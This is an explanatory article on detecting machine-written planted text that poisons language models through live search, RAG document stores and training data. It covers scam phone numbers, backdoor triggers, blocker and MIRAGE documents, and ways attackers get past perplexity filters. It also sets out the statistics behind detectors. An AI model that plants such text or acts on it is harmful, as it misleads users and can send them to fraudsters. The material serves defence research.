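# Detecting Machine-Written Planted Text When Fluency Gives No Signal

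## What planted text is and why it is hard to find

Planted text is text that someone places where an AI system will read it, to change the system's answers or actions. Security researchers also call it poison. It can be a product review, a comment under a news story, a PDF on a university server or a page in a company's wiki. The target is usually a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. A language model learns to predict the next word from a very large body of text. Nearly all its information about the world comes from text that strangers wrote, so anyone who can add to that text has some chance of altering its answers.

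Spammers have planted text to manipulate search engines for years, and for much of that time it was written badly enough for filters to detect. Language models now write such text as fluently as people do.

### Three ways in

Planted text reaches a model through live web search, a document store or training data. The routes differ most in how long the attacker has to wait.

Planted text reaches chatbot answers most quickly through live web search. When a question calls for current facts, many chatbots search the web and write their answers from the top results, so a page posted in the morning can shape an answer that afternoon. In September 2026 three Israeli security researchers, Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz, described a fraud that depends on this. Scammers post fake customer-service contacts for well-known companies, and a traveller who asks a chatbot how to cancel a flight may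 get the number of the scammers' call centre. According to Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026), the researchers' detection system found active attacks on 374 brands, including Delta, Lufthansa, Airbnb and Wells Fargo, with thousands of new posts a day on government, university and social media sites. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские эксперты* (2026) gives the campaign's name as Dark Sourcery and lists reviews, PDF files and whole fake support pages among the planted material. Whoever answers the phone offers to help, then asks for card details or charges far more than the airline would.

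The scammers changed what the model would find, without breaking into the model itself. Taking the posts down only partly helps, because archived copies still turn up in searches. Google told the researchers that misleading AI answers fell outside its programme for rewarding vulnerability reports. OpenAI closed their report because a chatbot's answers vary from one query to the next and it could not reproduce the findings. That variation does make false numbers hard to reproduce and measure, but a number that appears in one answer out of twenty still earns the scammers money. The figure of 374 counts the brands that scammers targeted, not those for which a chatbot gave out a false number, and neither outlet reports how often that happened. The trick was not new, since Gizmodo had earlier covered a report by the security company Aurascape on scam numbers appearing in Perplexity and in Google's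 AI Overviews.

A document store is a collection, such as a company's manuals, support tickets and wiki pages, that a system searches to answer questions. In this set-up, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component picks the few passages that best match the question, and the language model answers from those. The store may hold millions of documents, but an attacker only needs to get planted text into the few passages retrieved for the targeted question. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, reports that PoisonedRAG, an older attack, had a success rate above 90% with five planted documents per target question. The attacker also needs a way to add text to the store. This is easy if the store takes in public web pages, but inside a company it may require an account or a careless rule about uploads.

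Planting text in training data is the slow route. A developer gathers text from the web, cleans it and trains a model on it. Taking down the web page afterward doesn't remove what the model learned from the planted text. The attacker may wait months and cannot know in advance whether the training data will include the text.

### From a comment box to a training set

Early research on poisoning training data focused on sources that developers were known to use. Researchers showed that an attacker could edit Wikipedia at the right moment, or buy expired web addresses that a published dataset still pointed to. Buying enough addresses to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a large set of captioned images, would cost about $60, according to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*. But Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open training corpus. Most of such a corpus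 comes from ordinary websites that no attacker would think to single out. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) asked whether an attacker could poison a corpus through those sites using only their comment boxes.

Graf and colleagues multiply three probabilities to get their estimate. The first is the chance that a page accepts comments. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that most open training sets draw on, and found comments on 3.4% of them.

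The second concerns text extraction, the step at which software strips menus, boilerplate and code from a page and keeps the prose. Posting test comments on live sites might have harmed somebody, so the team worked on saved copies. They replaced the real comments with question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words, then ran a standard extractor on the pages. The extractor kept 71.9% of the inserted comments.

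Then the cleaning starts, and here most pages drop out. Rules about length, repetition, symbols and blocked addresses let 28.8% of the pages pass. An English-language filter kept 40.4% of those, and a classifier that scores writing quality kept 47.1% of what remained. Together that leaves 5.5%. The whole chain is

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or about 0.13%. An attempt on a page picked at random has roughly one chance in 750 of ending up in the training set.

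The filters were probably reacting mostly to the page around a planted comment. Pages that still had their original, innocent comments survived the cleaning stage 7.2% of the time, not much more than the 5.5% for pages with planted ones. Graf and colleagues also had the language model GPT-4.1 revise the planted comments over several rounds, using the filters' results as feedback, and survival did not rise significantly. The likely reason is that these filters score a whole page at a time, so forty words at the bottom of a long travel blog hardly change the score, however they are worded.

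The 3.4% probably overstates the attacker's opportunities. In a separate tally of 372,883 pages with comment systems, only 84,429 accepted posts without an account, and a saved page doesn't show whether the server runs spam protection. If attackers could use only the account-free pages, the overall figure would fall to about 0.03%. The 5.5% comes from one cleaning pipeline, Dolma 3's, and commercial developers may clean their data quite differently. Not every opening on a web page leads into a training set. Graf and colleagues also checked online advertising, which lets anyone with a budget put words on other people's sites. They found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots in the archived pages, because the advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's code, which Common Crawl's software does not do.

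Whether 0.13% is a lot depends on how many planted documents an attack needs, and the best-known answer is 250. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) reported this figure in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, after training 72 models from scratch to study backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. Each planted document contained a snippet of ordinary text, then the trigger, then a long run of random gibberish, to teach the model to answer the trigger with gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but 250 were enough for every model size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The largest model had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, and the planted documents made up only 0.00016% of its training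 data. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, which for a large model would mean planting an impossible volume of text.

An attacker would have to try to plant text on about 190,000 pages (250 divided by 0.0013). Graf and colleagues allow for a range of 100,000 to a million, and judge that automated commenting could reach that many.

The two experiments behind this division are not very comparable. Souly's documents averaged 1,680 tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) and were mostly noise, while Graf's averaged 37.5 words. Cleaning pipelines are best at removing noise. Some developers now have a language model paraphrase web pages before training on them. When Graf and colleagues put planted text through such a rewrite, fluent claims that one brand was better than another survived in 65.3% of documents, and random characters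 survived in 1.2%. So the figure of 250 holds for poison that this cleaning would mostly destroy, and nobody has shown that it holds for short, fluent comments.

Graf's own training experiment is better evidence for those. The team wrote short exchanges by hand that favoured one company over a rival (Citroen over Renault, for instance), mixed them into the training data of models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, and measured how often each model gave the higher probability to the sentence that favoured the attacker's choice. The largest model did so 52.5% of the time when trained on clean data and 63.7% of the time when planted text made up 0.001% of the tokens. In a training run of roughly 52 billion tokens, that share is about half a million tokens, or something like ten thousand comments. After instruction tuning, the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, the gap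 between the poisoned and the clean model shrank from 11.2 percentage points to 2.3.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoor would survive realistic training of that kind. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) later did so for a more complex behaviour, and its results are a good reason not to assume that 250 planted documents are always enough. With 2,500 or even 50,000 planted documents in the training data of a 4-billion-parameter model, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts after the later stages of training, even with 32 tries allowed for each prompt.

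Anthropic, the AI company that ran the 250-document study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender. The attacker has to commit to a text first, and the developer then has time to inspect both the data and the finished model. This seems right for training data, but it applies poorly to live search, where a system has perhaps a second or two between fetching a page and answering from it.

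### Machine-written, false or planted

People tend to confuse whether a machine wrote a suspicious text, whether the text is false, and whether somebody planted it, but answering yes to one of these questions does not answer the other two.

Whether text is planted doesn't depend on whether a machine wrote it or whether it is false. A guesthouse owner who has a chatbot translate the correct opening hours into English for the guesthouse's website isn't planting text, because the hours are there for guests to read. Nor is a retired engineer who misremembers the year a bridge opened and types it into a forum. But if a manufacturer's employee writes, by hand and truthfully, that the firm's kettle won a design award, and pastes the sentence under two hundred articles so that chatbots will bring it up, that text is planted. People also wrote the brand comparisons in Graf's training experiment, and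 a claim that one car is more comfortable than another is hard to call true or false.

All three can coincide. Lawfare describes a Russian influence operation whose sites looked like local newspapers, had names like "Boston Times" and "Flagstaff Post", and ran partly on AI-generated text. In a July 2024 audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, ten leading chatbots repeated the operation's false stories 31.75% of the time. NewsGuard also exposed the Russian propaganda network Pravda, which Ynetnews' *From Russia to Iran* presents as a case of manipulation through chatbots.

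The distinction matters because most available tools answer one of the first two questions. A detector of machine writing would flag the guesthouse and a fact-checker would flag the engineer, but neither would flag the kettle. Whether text is planted depends on its purpose and placement. The same sentence can be an honest remark on one page and planted text when it appears on two hundred, so the words alone can't settle the question. Anyone looking for planted text has to work from clues, each of which is only somewhat more common in planted text than in honest text.

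### How much a detector's alarm is worth

Such clues are hard to rely on because planted text is rare. Suppose that a collection holds a million texts and that 100 of them are planted, so the share of planted texts, called the base rate, is 0.01%. Suppose also that a detector catches 90% of planted texts and has a false-positive rate of 1%, meaning it wrongly flags 1% of honest texts.

The detector finds 90 of the 100 planted texts, but it also flags 1% of the 999,900 honest ones, which is 9,999. Only 90 of the 10,089 flagged texts, or 0.9%, are planted, even though most people would call this detector very good.

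The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an alarm suggests that a text is planted. It is how many times more probable the alarm is if the text is planted than if it is not, which here is 0.90 divided by 0.01, or 90. Multiplying the odds before the alarm by this ratio gives the odds after it. The odds that a text is planted start at 100 to 999,900, or about 1 to 10,000. One alarm raises them to about 1 to 111, so even with evidence this strong, the text is still almost certainly honest.

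A second signal of the same strength multiplies the odds by 90 again, provided that it is independent of the first, meaning that the two go wrong on different texts. The odds are then about 81 to 100, and the probability that a text with both flags is planted comes to about 45%. A third takes it nearly to certainty, at a price in texts missed:

| Independent signals that must all flag a text | Planted texts found (of 100) | Honest texts flagged (of 999,900) | Probability that a flagged text is planted |
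|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Two | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Three | 73 | 1 | 99% |

Published tests of detectors often report none of this and give an AUROC instead. The AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a random planted text a higher score than a random honest one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It is convenient because it doesn't depend on the alarm threshold or the base rate, but it can mislead when planted texts are rare. The detector above might have an AUROC of about 0.95. So might another that catches nothing until its threshold is loose enough to flag 5% of honest texts, and then catches everything. On a million documents, the second would produce about 50,000 false alarms before its first success. For rare events, a useful test should report how many planted texts a detector catches at a very low false-positive rate, which the AUROC doesn't measure.

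The base rate is mostly guesswork, and it varies enormously between the routes. The 250 documents in Souly's largest model were 0.00016% of the training tokens, about sixty times rarer than 100 in a million. If texts were planted at that rate, a text with two independent flags would have about a 1.3% chance of being planted, and it would take three flags to pass 50%. In a RAG system under attack, by contrast, five of the ten passages fetched for a question might be planted. The base rate among those ten is then 50%, and one flag from the same detector raises the probability to about 99%. But hardly any questions are under attack at a given moment, and the system cannot identify which ones are.

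Every row of the table after the first assumes that the detectors are independent, which is harder to achieve than it looks. Two detectors that both respond to smooth, predictable wording will tend to raise false alarms on the same honest texts, such as press releases and product manuals. If half of the first detector's false alarms also set off the second, both detectors flag about 5,000 honest texts instead of 100, and the probability that a text flagged by both is planted falls from 45% to 1.6%.

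## Why fluency scores miss planted text

Odd wording was once a good clue that somebody had planted a text. The usual way to look for it is to measure how well a language model can predict the words. Filters that do this, called likelihood-based detectors, need no examples of earlier attacks and no information about the author, so they are easy to run on millions of documents. They worked well against the first generation of planted text, but they work badly against text written by a language model. On some collections, they remove genuine documents and keep the planted ones.

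### Perplexity and two related scores

A language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. To score a finished text, a program runs the model along it and records the probability of each word that did come next. Perplexity turns these probabilities into one number:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) )

Here n is the number of words (in practice, tokens), and each p is the probability of one word given all the words before it. Take four words with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their natural logarithms are −0.69, −1.39, −0.69 and −1.39, and the average is −1.04. Raising e to the power 1.04 gives a perplexity of 2.83, the same as if each word had been picked from 2.83 equally likely words. Perplexity is low for predictable text and very high for gibberish. Some researchers instead report the log-perplexity, which is 1.04 in this example.

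Perplexity depends on the scoring model as well as the text. A perplexity of 12 may mean different things in two experiments, so only comparisons within one experiment are safe.

Average log-rank uses only the order of the model's probabilities, not their size. At each position, the program sorts the model's whole vocabulary from most to least likely and records the actual word's rank. If the four words above ranked 1, 2, 1 and 3, the average of the logarithms of those ranks is 0.45. Log-rank and perplexity differ most where many words would fit. After "Her name was", even the most likely name may have a probability of only 5%. That name adds 3.0 to the sum used to calculate perplexity and nothing to the sum used to calculate log-rank.

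Both scores rise when the subject itself is strange. If somebody asks a chatbot for a story about a lighthouse keeper who races snails, the story will be fluent but full of improbable words, because the scoring model is given only the story and not the request. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) corrects for this by dividing the text's log-perplexity under one model by a baseline for how unpredictable the passage is. The baseline takes the first model's likely next words at each position and averages how improbable they are under a second, similar model. If the snail story has a log-perplexity of 2.4 and a baseline of 3.0, its ratio is 0.8. A plainer text with the same log-perplexity and a baseline of 2.4 gets 1.0. Low ratios point to a machine author. Binoculars tests whether a machine wrote the text, so an honest web page that a chatbot translated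 would tend to score low too.

### When poison was gibberish

Early attacks often used a program that replaced one token at a time and kept the changes that brought the text closer to the attacker's goal, such as a high search ranking. The goal did not include grammatical text, so the result tended to be strings of unrelated fragments that no language model would predict.

A blocker document, a kind of planted text introduced in 2024, makes a RAG system decline to answer one particular question. High perplexity made these documents easy to catch. Their inventors used Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, to score about 680 blockers and 250 clean documents retrieved for the same questions. The blockers had an average perplexity of 290.64, against 15.93 for the clean documents, and perplexity separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.95. Paraphrasing the blockers with a language model reduced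 their success rate to below 10%, because the effect depended on the exact tokens. The inventors also warned that an attacker could evade a perplexity filter by optimizing the blockers for natural wording as well.

Later attackers could produce fluent text without a special technique by having a language model write it. In *MIRAGE*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) had a model draft a whole misleading document and revise it over many rounds, with other models standing in for the target system. On biomedical questions, the planted documents had a median log-perplexity of about 1.0 when scored with Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, which was similar to the honest documents. Documents from GCG, a well-known method that optimises text token by token, came close to 5.0. If these are natural logarithms, the perplexities are about 2.7 and nearly 150.

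The garbled documents were also less effective as attacks. GCG's documents never reached the top five search results in this test. Documents from corpus poisoning, another token-level method, reached the top five for 66% of the questions but misled the model in only 38% of those cases. MIRAGE's documents reached the top five for 76% of the questions, and 78% of the resulting answers repeated the false claim. The comparison is a little unfair to the older methods, which normally rely on inside access to the target, because this test didn't allow that access. Paraphrasing worked well against the blockers but cut MIRAGE's success only from 78% to 74%, since a false claim survives a change of wording.

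Chen and colleagues also asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to sort poisoned documents from honest ones. It caught every GCG document but only 2.6% of MIRAGE's. It never flagged an honest document, but it missed too many of MIRAGE's to be a useful defence against that attack.

### More tests on model-written poison

GraphRAG is a variant of RAG that turns a document collection into a network of facts, such as which technique a piece of malware uses, and answers questions by following the links. *GraphRAG under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that plants short, coherent narratives asserting a false link. One false link can spoil the answers to several questions. Perplexity separated narratives written by GPT-4o from clean text with an AUROC of 0.53, barely better than guessing. For narratives written by a Llama model, the AUROC was 0.68, and a threshold that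 caught 80% of the planted text also flagged 60% of the clean text. A flag at that threshold raises the odds that a text is planted by a factor of only 1.3.

These two AUROCs are weaker evidence than they look. The paper names cl100k_base as the scoring model, but cl100k_base is a tokenizer. It splits text into tokens and assigns no probabilities, so some other model must have produced the scores.

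Perplexity did just as badly on training data. In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) poisoned reasoning traces, the step-by-step workings from which a model learns to solve problems. They left every question and final answer unchanged but added a bias to the steps, such as a preference for a certain VPN service in the solution to a chemistry problem. After training on 1,000 traces, ten of them poisoned, the model recommended the service in 69% of its answers about online privacy.

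They then scored 100 poisoned and 100 clean traces. A perplexity threshold that caught 15% of the poisoned traces also removed 18% of the clean ones. Taken literally, this means a flagged trace is slightly less likely to be poisoned than an unflagged one, though with samples this small the difference could easily be chance. At these rates, filtering a dataset of 1,000 traces with ten poisoned ones would remove one or two of the ten and about 178 clean traces. The comparison is flawed because the poisoned traces all came from organic chemistry, while the clean ones came from physics, mathematics, biology and crossword puzzles. Text on some subjects is more predictable than on others, so the difference in subject could have masked a difference between poisoned and clean traces.

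### When the planted text is the more fluent

A filter that can't tell planted from honest text only wastes effort, but in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) found a case where the filter favours the attacker. Their attack, DEJA, plants documents that describe invented disputes between sources. A model that reads one gives a cautious, vague answer. For example, when asked about the origin of a song, it discusses the song at length without giving a definite answer.

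The team used Llama-2-7B to measure the perplexity of DEJA's planted documents and of honest documents from three collections. Each collection had 236 to 275 planted documents and 477 to 495 honest ones. To calculate the AUROCs, the team treated high perplexity as suspicious, as the usual filter does.

| Collection | Mean perplexity, honest | Mean perplexity, planted | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (general knowledge) | 29.0 | 12.2 | 0.548 |
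| HotpotQA (questions that need several facts) | 13.3 | 13.1 | 0.760 |
| FiQA (finance) | 20.1 | 11.4 | 0.197 |

On the collection in the first row, the filter was close to guessing, even though planted text had a much lower mean perplexity. The AUROC of 0.548 means that a random planted document had a higher perplexity than a random honest one slightly more than half the time. A typical honest document scored about the same as a planted one, but a few had enormous perplexities that pulled up the honest mean. Honest scores had a standard deviation of 101.1, against 2.1 for planted ones. HotpotQA has the opposite pattern, with almost equal means and an AUROC of 0.760. That is some separation, but Zhang and colleagues report that any useful threshold would also flag many honest documents.

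On FiQA, a random planted document had lower perplexity than a random honest one about 80% of the time. Suppose a defender discards every document with a perplexity above 17. Nearly all the planted documents would pass, since their perplexity averaged 11.4 with a standard deviation of 1.9, but the average honest document, at 20.1, would be discarded. Planted documents would then make up a larger share of the collection than before. The same thing can happen within a single search. If five of ten retrieved passages are planted and the filter discards two honest ones, the planted share rises from 50% to 62.5%.

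Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to their optimisation process, which produces unusually coherent documents. A simpler cause probably also contributes. A language model picks words it rates as likely, and the scoring model, trained on much the same kind of text, tends to rate the same words as likely. People write less predictably. They misspell words, leave sentences unfinished, and quote prices and product codes, all of which are common in finance forums.

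Machine-written text is not necessarily more fluent than human text, and researchers have disagreed about which to expect. Liang and colleagues expected machine-written text to have higher perplexity because earlier work had reported that. In an experiment with planted forum comments, however, the planted text was again more fluent, and the AUROC was at most 0.675.

### Flagging low perplexity instead

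Flagging low perplexity instead of high perplexity can detect planted text that is too smooth, but it doesn't work on every collection. The change raises AUROC from 0.197 to 0.803 on FiQA and lowers it from 0.760 to 0.240 on HotpotQA. A defender would have to know in advance whether a particular attack produces text with lower or higher perplexity than the rest of the collection.

Even on FiQA, a perplexity threshold that caught half of the planted documents would also discard about 20% of the honest ones. The planted documents clustered around a perplexity of 11.4, and the AUROC implies that roughly a fifth of honest documents scored lower than that. Being flagged would multiply the odds that a document was planted by about 2.5, which is far too little when planted text is rare. Zhang and colleagues argue that the honest documents lost would be the most reliable ones. They did not measure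 reliability, but carefully edited prose, such as an encyclopedia entry or official guidance, does tend to be predictable and therefore to have low perplexity.

A two-sided threshold flags text that is either too surprising or too smooth. This would catch gibberish and perhaps some of FiQA's poison. It wouldn't help on Natural Questions, because the planted documents score in the middle of the honest range, which the filter keeps. The planted scores are tightly clustered, so the defender could instead flag a narrow band around 12, but many honest documents probably fall in that band too.

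The band of scores that planted text falls in would also move, because attackers choose how predictable their text is. They do this partly by raising the sampling temperature, which makes a language model pick less likely words more often. In an experiment with AI forecasting systems, a filter for low-perplexity (highly predictable) text caught every planted text until the attacker raised the temperature, after which it caught 31%. Each time a defender responds by raising the threshold, the filter discards more honest writing.

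### Comparing parts of the same text

Perplexity is an average over the whole text, so a short insertion has little effect on it. For example, a 1,000-word blog post might contain 40 words of gibberish. If the ordinary words have a log-perplexity of 3.0 and the gibberish 6.0, the whole post comes to 3.12. Its perplexity rises from about 20 to 23, well within the normal range for blog posts. Several detectors therefore divide a text into pieces and look for one that differs from the rest. This method also shouldn't flag authors just because they always write oddly or always write smoothly.

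*Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGuard, a defence that splits each retrieved document in two and measures the perplexity of each half with GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model. RAGuard then compares the difference between the two perplexities, and the higher of the two, with the same measures for 1,000 random documents from the store. It flags a document if the difference is in the top or bottom 2.5% of that sample, or if the higher perplexity is in the top 2.5%.

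Cheng and colleagues tested RAGuard against PoisonedRAG, the attack that needs only five planted documents per question. With the two perplexity tests alone, RAGuard missed 10.7% of planted texts on Natural Questions, 29.5% on HotpotQA and 35.0% on MS MARCO, a large collection of web search questions. It wrongly flagged between 2.5% and 4.6% of honest texts. A filter on whole-document perplexity did much worse, missing 41% to 59% of planted texts and flagging 40% to 70% of honest ones. On Natural Questions, it flagged a larger share of honest texts (70%) than of planted ones (59%).

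The improvement is large, but it may depend on how PoisonedRAG builds its documents. One part of each document matches the question so that the text is retrieved, and another part carries the false answer. In the version that Cheng and colleagues focused on, the attacker knows the search component and can tune the matching part token by token. This makes the matching part rougher than the rest, a difference that a test comparing halves of a document is well suited to finding. Documents that a language model wrote from beginning to end, like MIRAGE's, don't have this difference.

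Cheng and colleagues tested RAGuard against two attackers who knew the defence. One had GPT-4 write the planted texts in ordinary prose, and the other had people rewrite them by hand. RAGuard missed at most 7.7% of these texts on any collection. But that result is for the complete system, which also filters out documents that resemble the question too closely. The paper does not report how the perplexity tests performed alone against these attackers, so the similarity filter may account for most of the detections.

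Some of the paper's figures are also hard to reconcile. The complete system flags a text if any of its three tests does, so it must flag at least as many honest texts as two of those tests alone. Yet for Natural Questions, the paper reports a false-positive rate of 2.8% for the complete system and 40.0% for a version with only two of the tests. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the exact rates may be unreliable.

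A finer method slides a short window along the text and looks for sudden jumps in the fluency score. In *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) built such a detector to test their own attack. The attack exploits synthetic data, which is text from one model that developers use to train another. Ordinary poison seldom spreads this way, because few of the questions developers use to generate the data concern the poisoned subject. The new attack hides a planted statement inside clean training samples on other subjects, so that the poisoned model repeats it in unrelated answers.

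The detector averages perplexity over three, five or seven neighbouring tokens and flags a sample when the average jumps past a threshold. The researchers ran it on statements dropped in at random and on several better-hidden versions of the attack, three of which are in the table:

| Where and how the attacker hid the statement | Caught, 3-token window | Caught, 5-token window | Caught, 7-token window |
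|---|---|---|---|
| At a random point | 87.2% | 72.4% | 40.8% |
| After a common phrase that many continuations could follow | 45.6% | 42.8% | 19.6% |
| The same, with linking text by a language model | 29.2% | 30.0% | 11.6% |
| The same, in a sample on a related subject | 33.2% | 27.6% | 10.0% |
| *Honest samples wrongly flagged* | 13.6% | 14.0% | 4.8% |

The three-token window does fairly well against statements planted at random points, detecting 87.2% of them. It loses most of its advantage when the attacker chooses a better position, which lowers detection to 45.6% without any rewriting. Adding linking text lowers it further, to 29.2%. An alarm then multiplies the odds that text was planted by about 2, compared with more than 6 for random placement.

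The paper reports that the detector's precision, the share of flagged samples that are poisoned, was 68% in the disguised case, on a test with equal numbers of poisoned and honest samples. In the attack itself, only 2% of the training samples were poisoned. At that rate, 1,000 samples would include 20 poisoned ones. The detector would flag about six of them and 133 honest samples, so its precision would be about 4%.

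Disguising the planted text weakened one attack but barely affected another. In the test where the planted statement praised a politician, 58% of the poisoned model's synthetic answers contained the statement when it was in plain quotation marks, but only 23% did when a language model wrote linking text for it. In a test with biased product recommendations, the share hardly changed, from 59% to 58%. A detector that forces attackers to accept weaker results is somewhat useful even when it catches few of them, but how useful varies a lot between attacks.

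### How good could any test of the words be?

These failures might only mean that perplexity is a crude measure and that a better one would succeed. The Neyman–Pearson lemma gives a partial answer. It shows that the best possible test of a text's words is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the text if it is planted divided by its probability if it is honest. Perplexity estimates something like the second probability and leaves out the first. A forum post full of typing errors is improbable as honest writing, but it may be even more improbable as planted writing, in which case its high perplexity is a reason to trust it.

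In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) derived a limit that applies even to the best test. The limit depends on the total variation distance, D, between two sources of text. For any set of texts, each source has some chance of producing a text in that set. D is the largest difference between the two sources' chances across all possible sets. It is 0 if the sources produce each text equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same text.

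The texts that a detector flags are one such set. Its detection rate can therefore exceed its false-positive rate by at most D. If D is 0.1 and the detector flags 1% of honest texts, it can catch at most 11% of the others. The AUROC is also the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate, and the highest curve that this rule permits gives

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + D − D²/2.

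For D = 0.1 the limit is 0.595, and for D = 0.5 it is 0.875. Sadasivan and colleagues made the argument about human and machine writing, but it holds for any two sources, including honest and planted text. It applies to every detector, however sophisticated, that works from the words of a single text.

How much the bound matters depends on D, which nobody can calculate for real writing. Sadasivan and colleagues estimated D for a family of older models and found that it shrank as the models got larger, which fits the change from blocker documents to MIRAGE. Their theorem doesn't prove that D is small today, and D could still be large for long documents. A low AUROC also doesn't rule out a useful detector. If D is 0.1, a detector could in principle catch 10% of planted texts with no false alarms, provided those texts share a feature that honest writing never has. GPT-4o mini's result on MIRAGE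 is a weaker example of this, with 2.6% caught and no false alarms.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that the bound looks much less severe when the detector has many texts from the same source, because small differences between sources add up. Suppose a test flags 55% of planted texts and 45% of honest ones. On a single text it is nearly worthless, with an AUROC of 0.55. If it is given 100 texts that are either all planted or all honest, it will flag about 55 in the first case and 45 in the second, with a typical chance variation of five either way. Counting the flags then gives an AUROC of about 0.92, which rises above 0.99 with 400 texts. The number of texts needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap between the two flag rates, so a test with a tenth of the gap needs a hundred times as many texts.

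Both results are correct, but they concern different questions. The reply helps a defender with a large batch of text from one source, such as several hundred reviews from a single account. The texts must be reasonably independent, because a hundred copies of one review provide no more information than one copy.

Somebody defending a RAG system may have only five planted documents to examine. Judging five texts together raises the AUROC in this example from 0.55 to about 0.62, but only if the defender already knows that they belong together. Mixing them with honest text removes that small gain. Among 100 documents of which five are planted, the expected number of flags is 45.5 instead of 45, a difference too small to distinguish from chance variation. The comment-box attack that Graf and colleagues studied has the same problem on a larger scale. It would supply thousands of texts from one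 source, but they would be scattered one to a page among strangers' comments, and a defender would have to work out which ones belong together before counting flags.

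## Detectors of machine authorship and the growth of machine-written web text

Perplexity reduces a text to one number, whereas a trained classifier learns from labelled examples and can use any pattern that separates machine writing from human writing. The best classifiers now recognise a page of machine-written prose almost every time. But about a quarter of web pages contain text that a language model wrote or edited, and most of those pages are presumably ordinary. Even a correct finding that a machine wrote a text is therefore weak evidence that somebody planted it.

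### How a trained classifier works

To build a classifier, a developer collects texts that people wrote, preferably before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and has language models write similar texts. Training then adjusts a neural network until it gives high scores to the machine-written texts and low scores to the human ones. The scores range from 0 to 1, and many products turn them into labels such as "human", "mixed" or "AI". Unlike a classifier, a likelihood score needs no labelled examples.

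Basani and Chen (2025), in *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection*, train a small classifier on measures of how surprising each token is to a language model. The classifier uses nine statistics, including how much the surprise varies and how sharply it jumps between neighbouring tokens. In a comparison of 200 human essays with 200 by GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, surprise varied more in the human essays.

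Either kind of detector needs a threshold. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, set one in the usual way. They scored half of their human-written documents, set the threshold at the score that only 1% exceeded, and tested it on the other half, where the false-positive rate was 1.1% in one collection and 0.9% in another. To lower the rate, a developer can find human-written texts that the classifier wrongly flags, add them to the training data and retrain. Pangram, which makes a widely used commercial detector, repeats this several times.

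A detector's false-positive rate holds only for text like that on which it was measured. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, set an open version of Pangram's classifier to flag 1% of human writing in a benchmark, then ran it on web pages archived before 2022, when machine-written text was rare. It flagged 4.5% of the English pages and 28.5% of the pages that mixed English with another language. The false positives clustered by site, so page templates may have caused many of them. The commercial version, Pangram 4, flagged only 2 of 20,100 pre-2022 pages.

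A detector's false-positive rate also depends on which results count as AI. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, a 2026 study, tested GPTZero, another commercial detector, on essays from before ChatGPT. GPTZero's false-positive rate was very low, but rose about tenfold when the study used a looser threshold and counted "mixed" results as AI.

### How accurate the best detectors are

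In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) compared detectors on about 36,000 documents from 24 public datasets. Pangram 4.1 caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts and flagged none of the 9,687 human ones. Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose Google model that the team simply asked who had written each text, also caught 97% and flagged one human text. One author works for Pangram, though the main finding is that general-purpose models have caught up with Pangram's detector.

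A detector that raises no false alarms in 9,687 texts could still wrongly flag up to about 0.03% of honest texts, or 300 in a million. *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives Pangram's own figure for version 4 as 0.0041%.

These results are consistent with the bound in the previous section. They mean that human and machine writing in these datasets differ a great deal, with a D of at least 0.97. They don't measure how far planted text differs from honest text when a machine wrote both.

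General-purpose models have quickly become better at identifying who wrote a piece of prose. In a smaller sample, GPT-4o, from 2024, was right 55% of the time, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was right 94% of the time. GPT-4o mini did poorly on MIRAGE's documents, but a current model would probably be better at recognising them as machine-written, though not necessarily as false.

Machine text is harder to detect when it imitates a particular author's style. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the June 2026 versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai. The detectors missed at most 1% of texts written from a plain request, but 10% to 18% of the imitations. In scientific writing, they missed 24% to 29% of the imitations. Planted text written as a research paper may therefore go undetected more often than a fake blog post.

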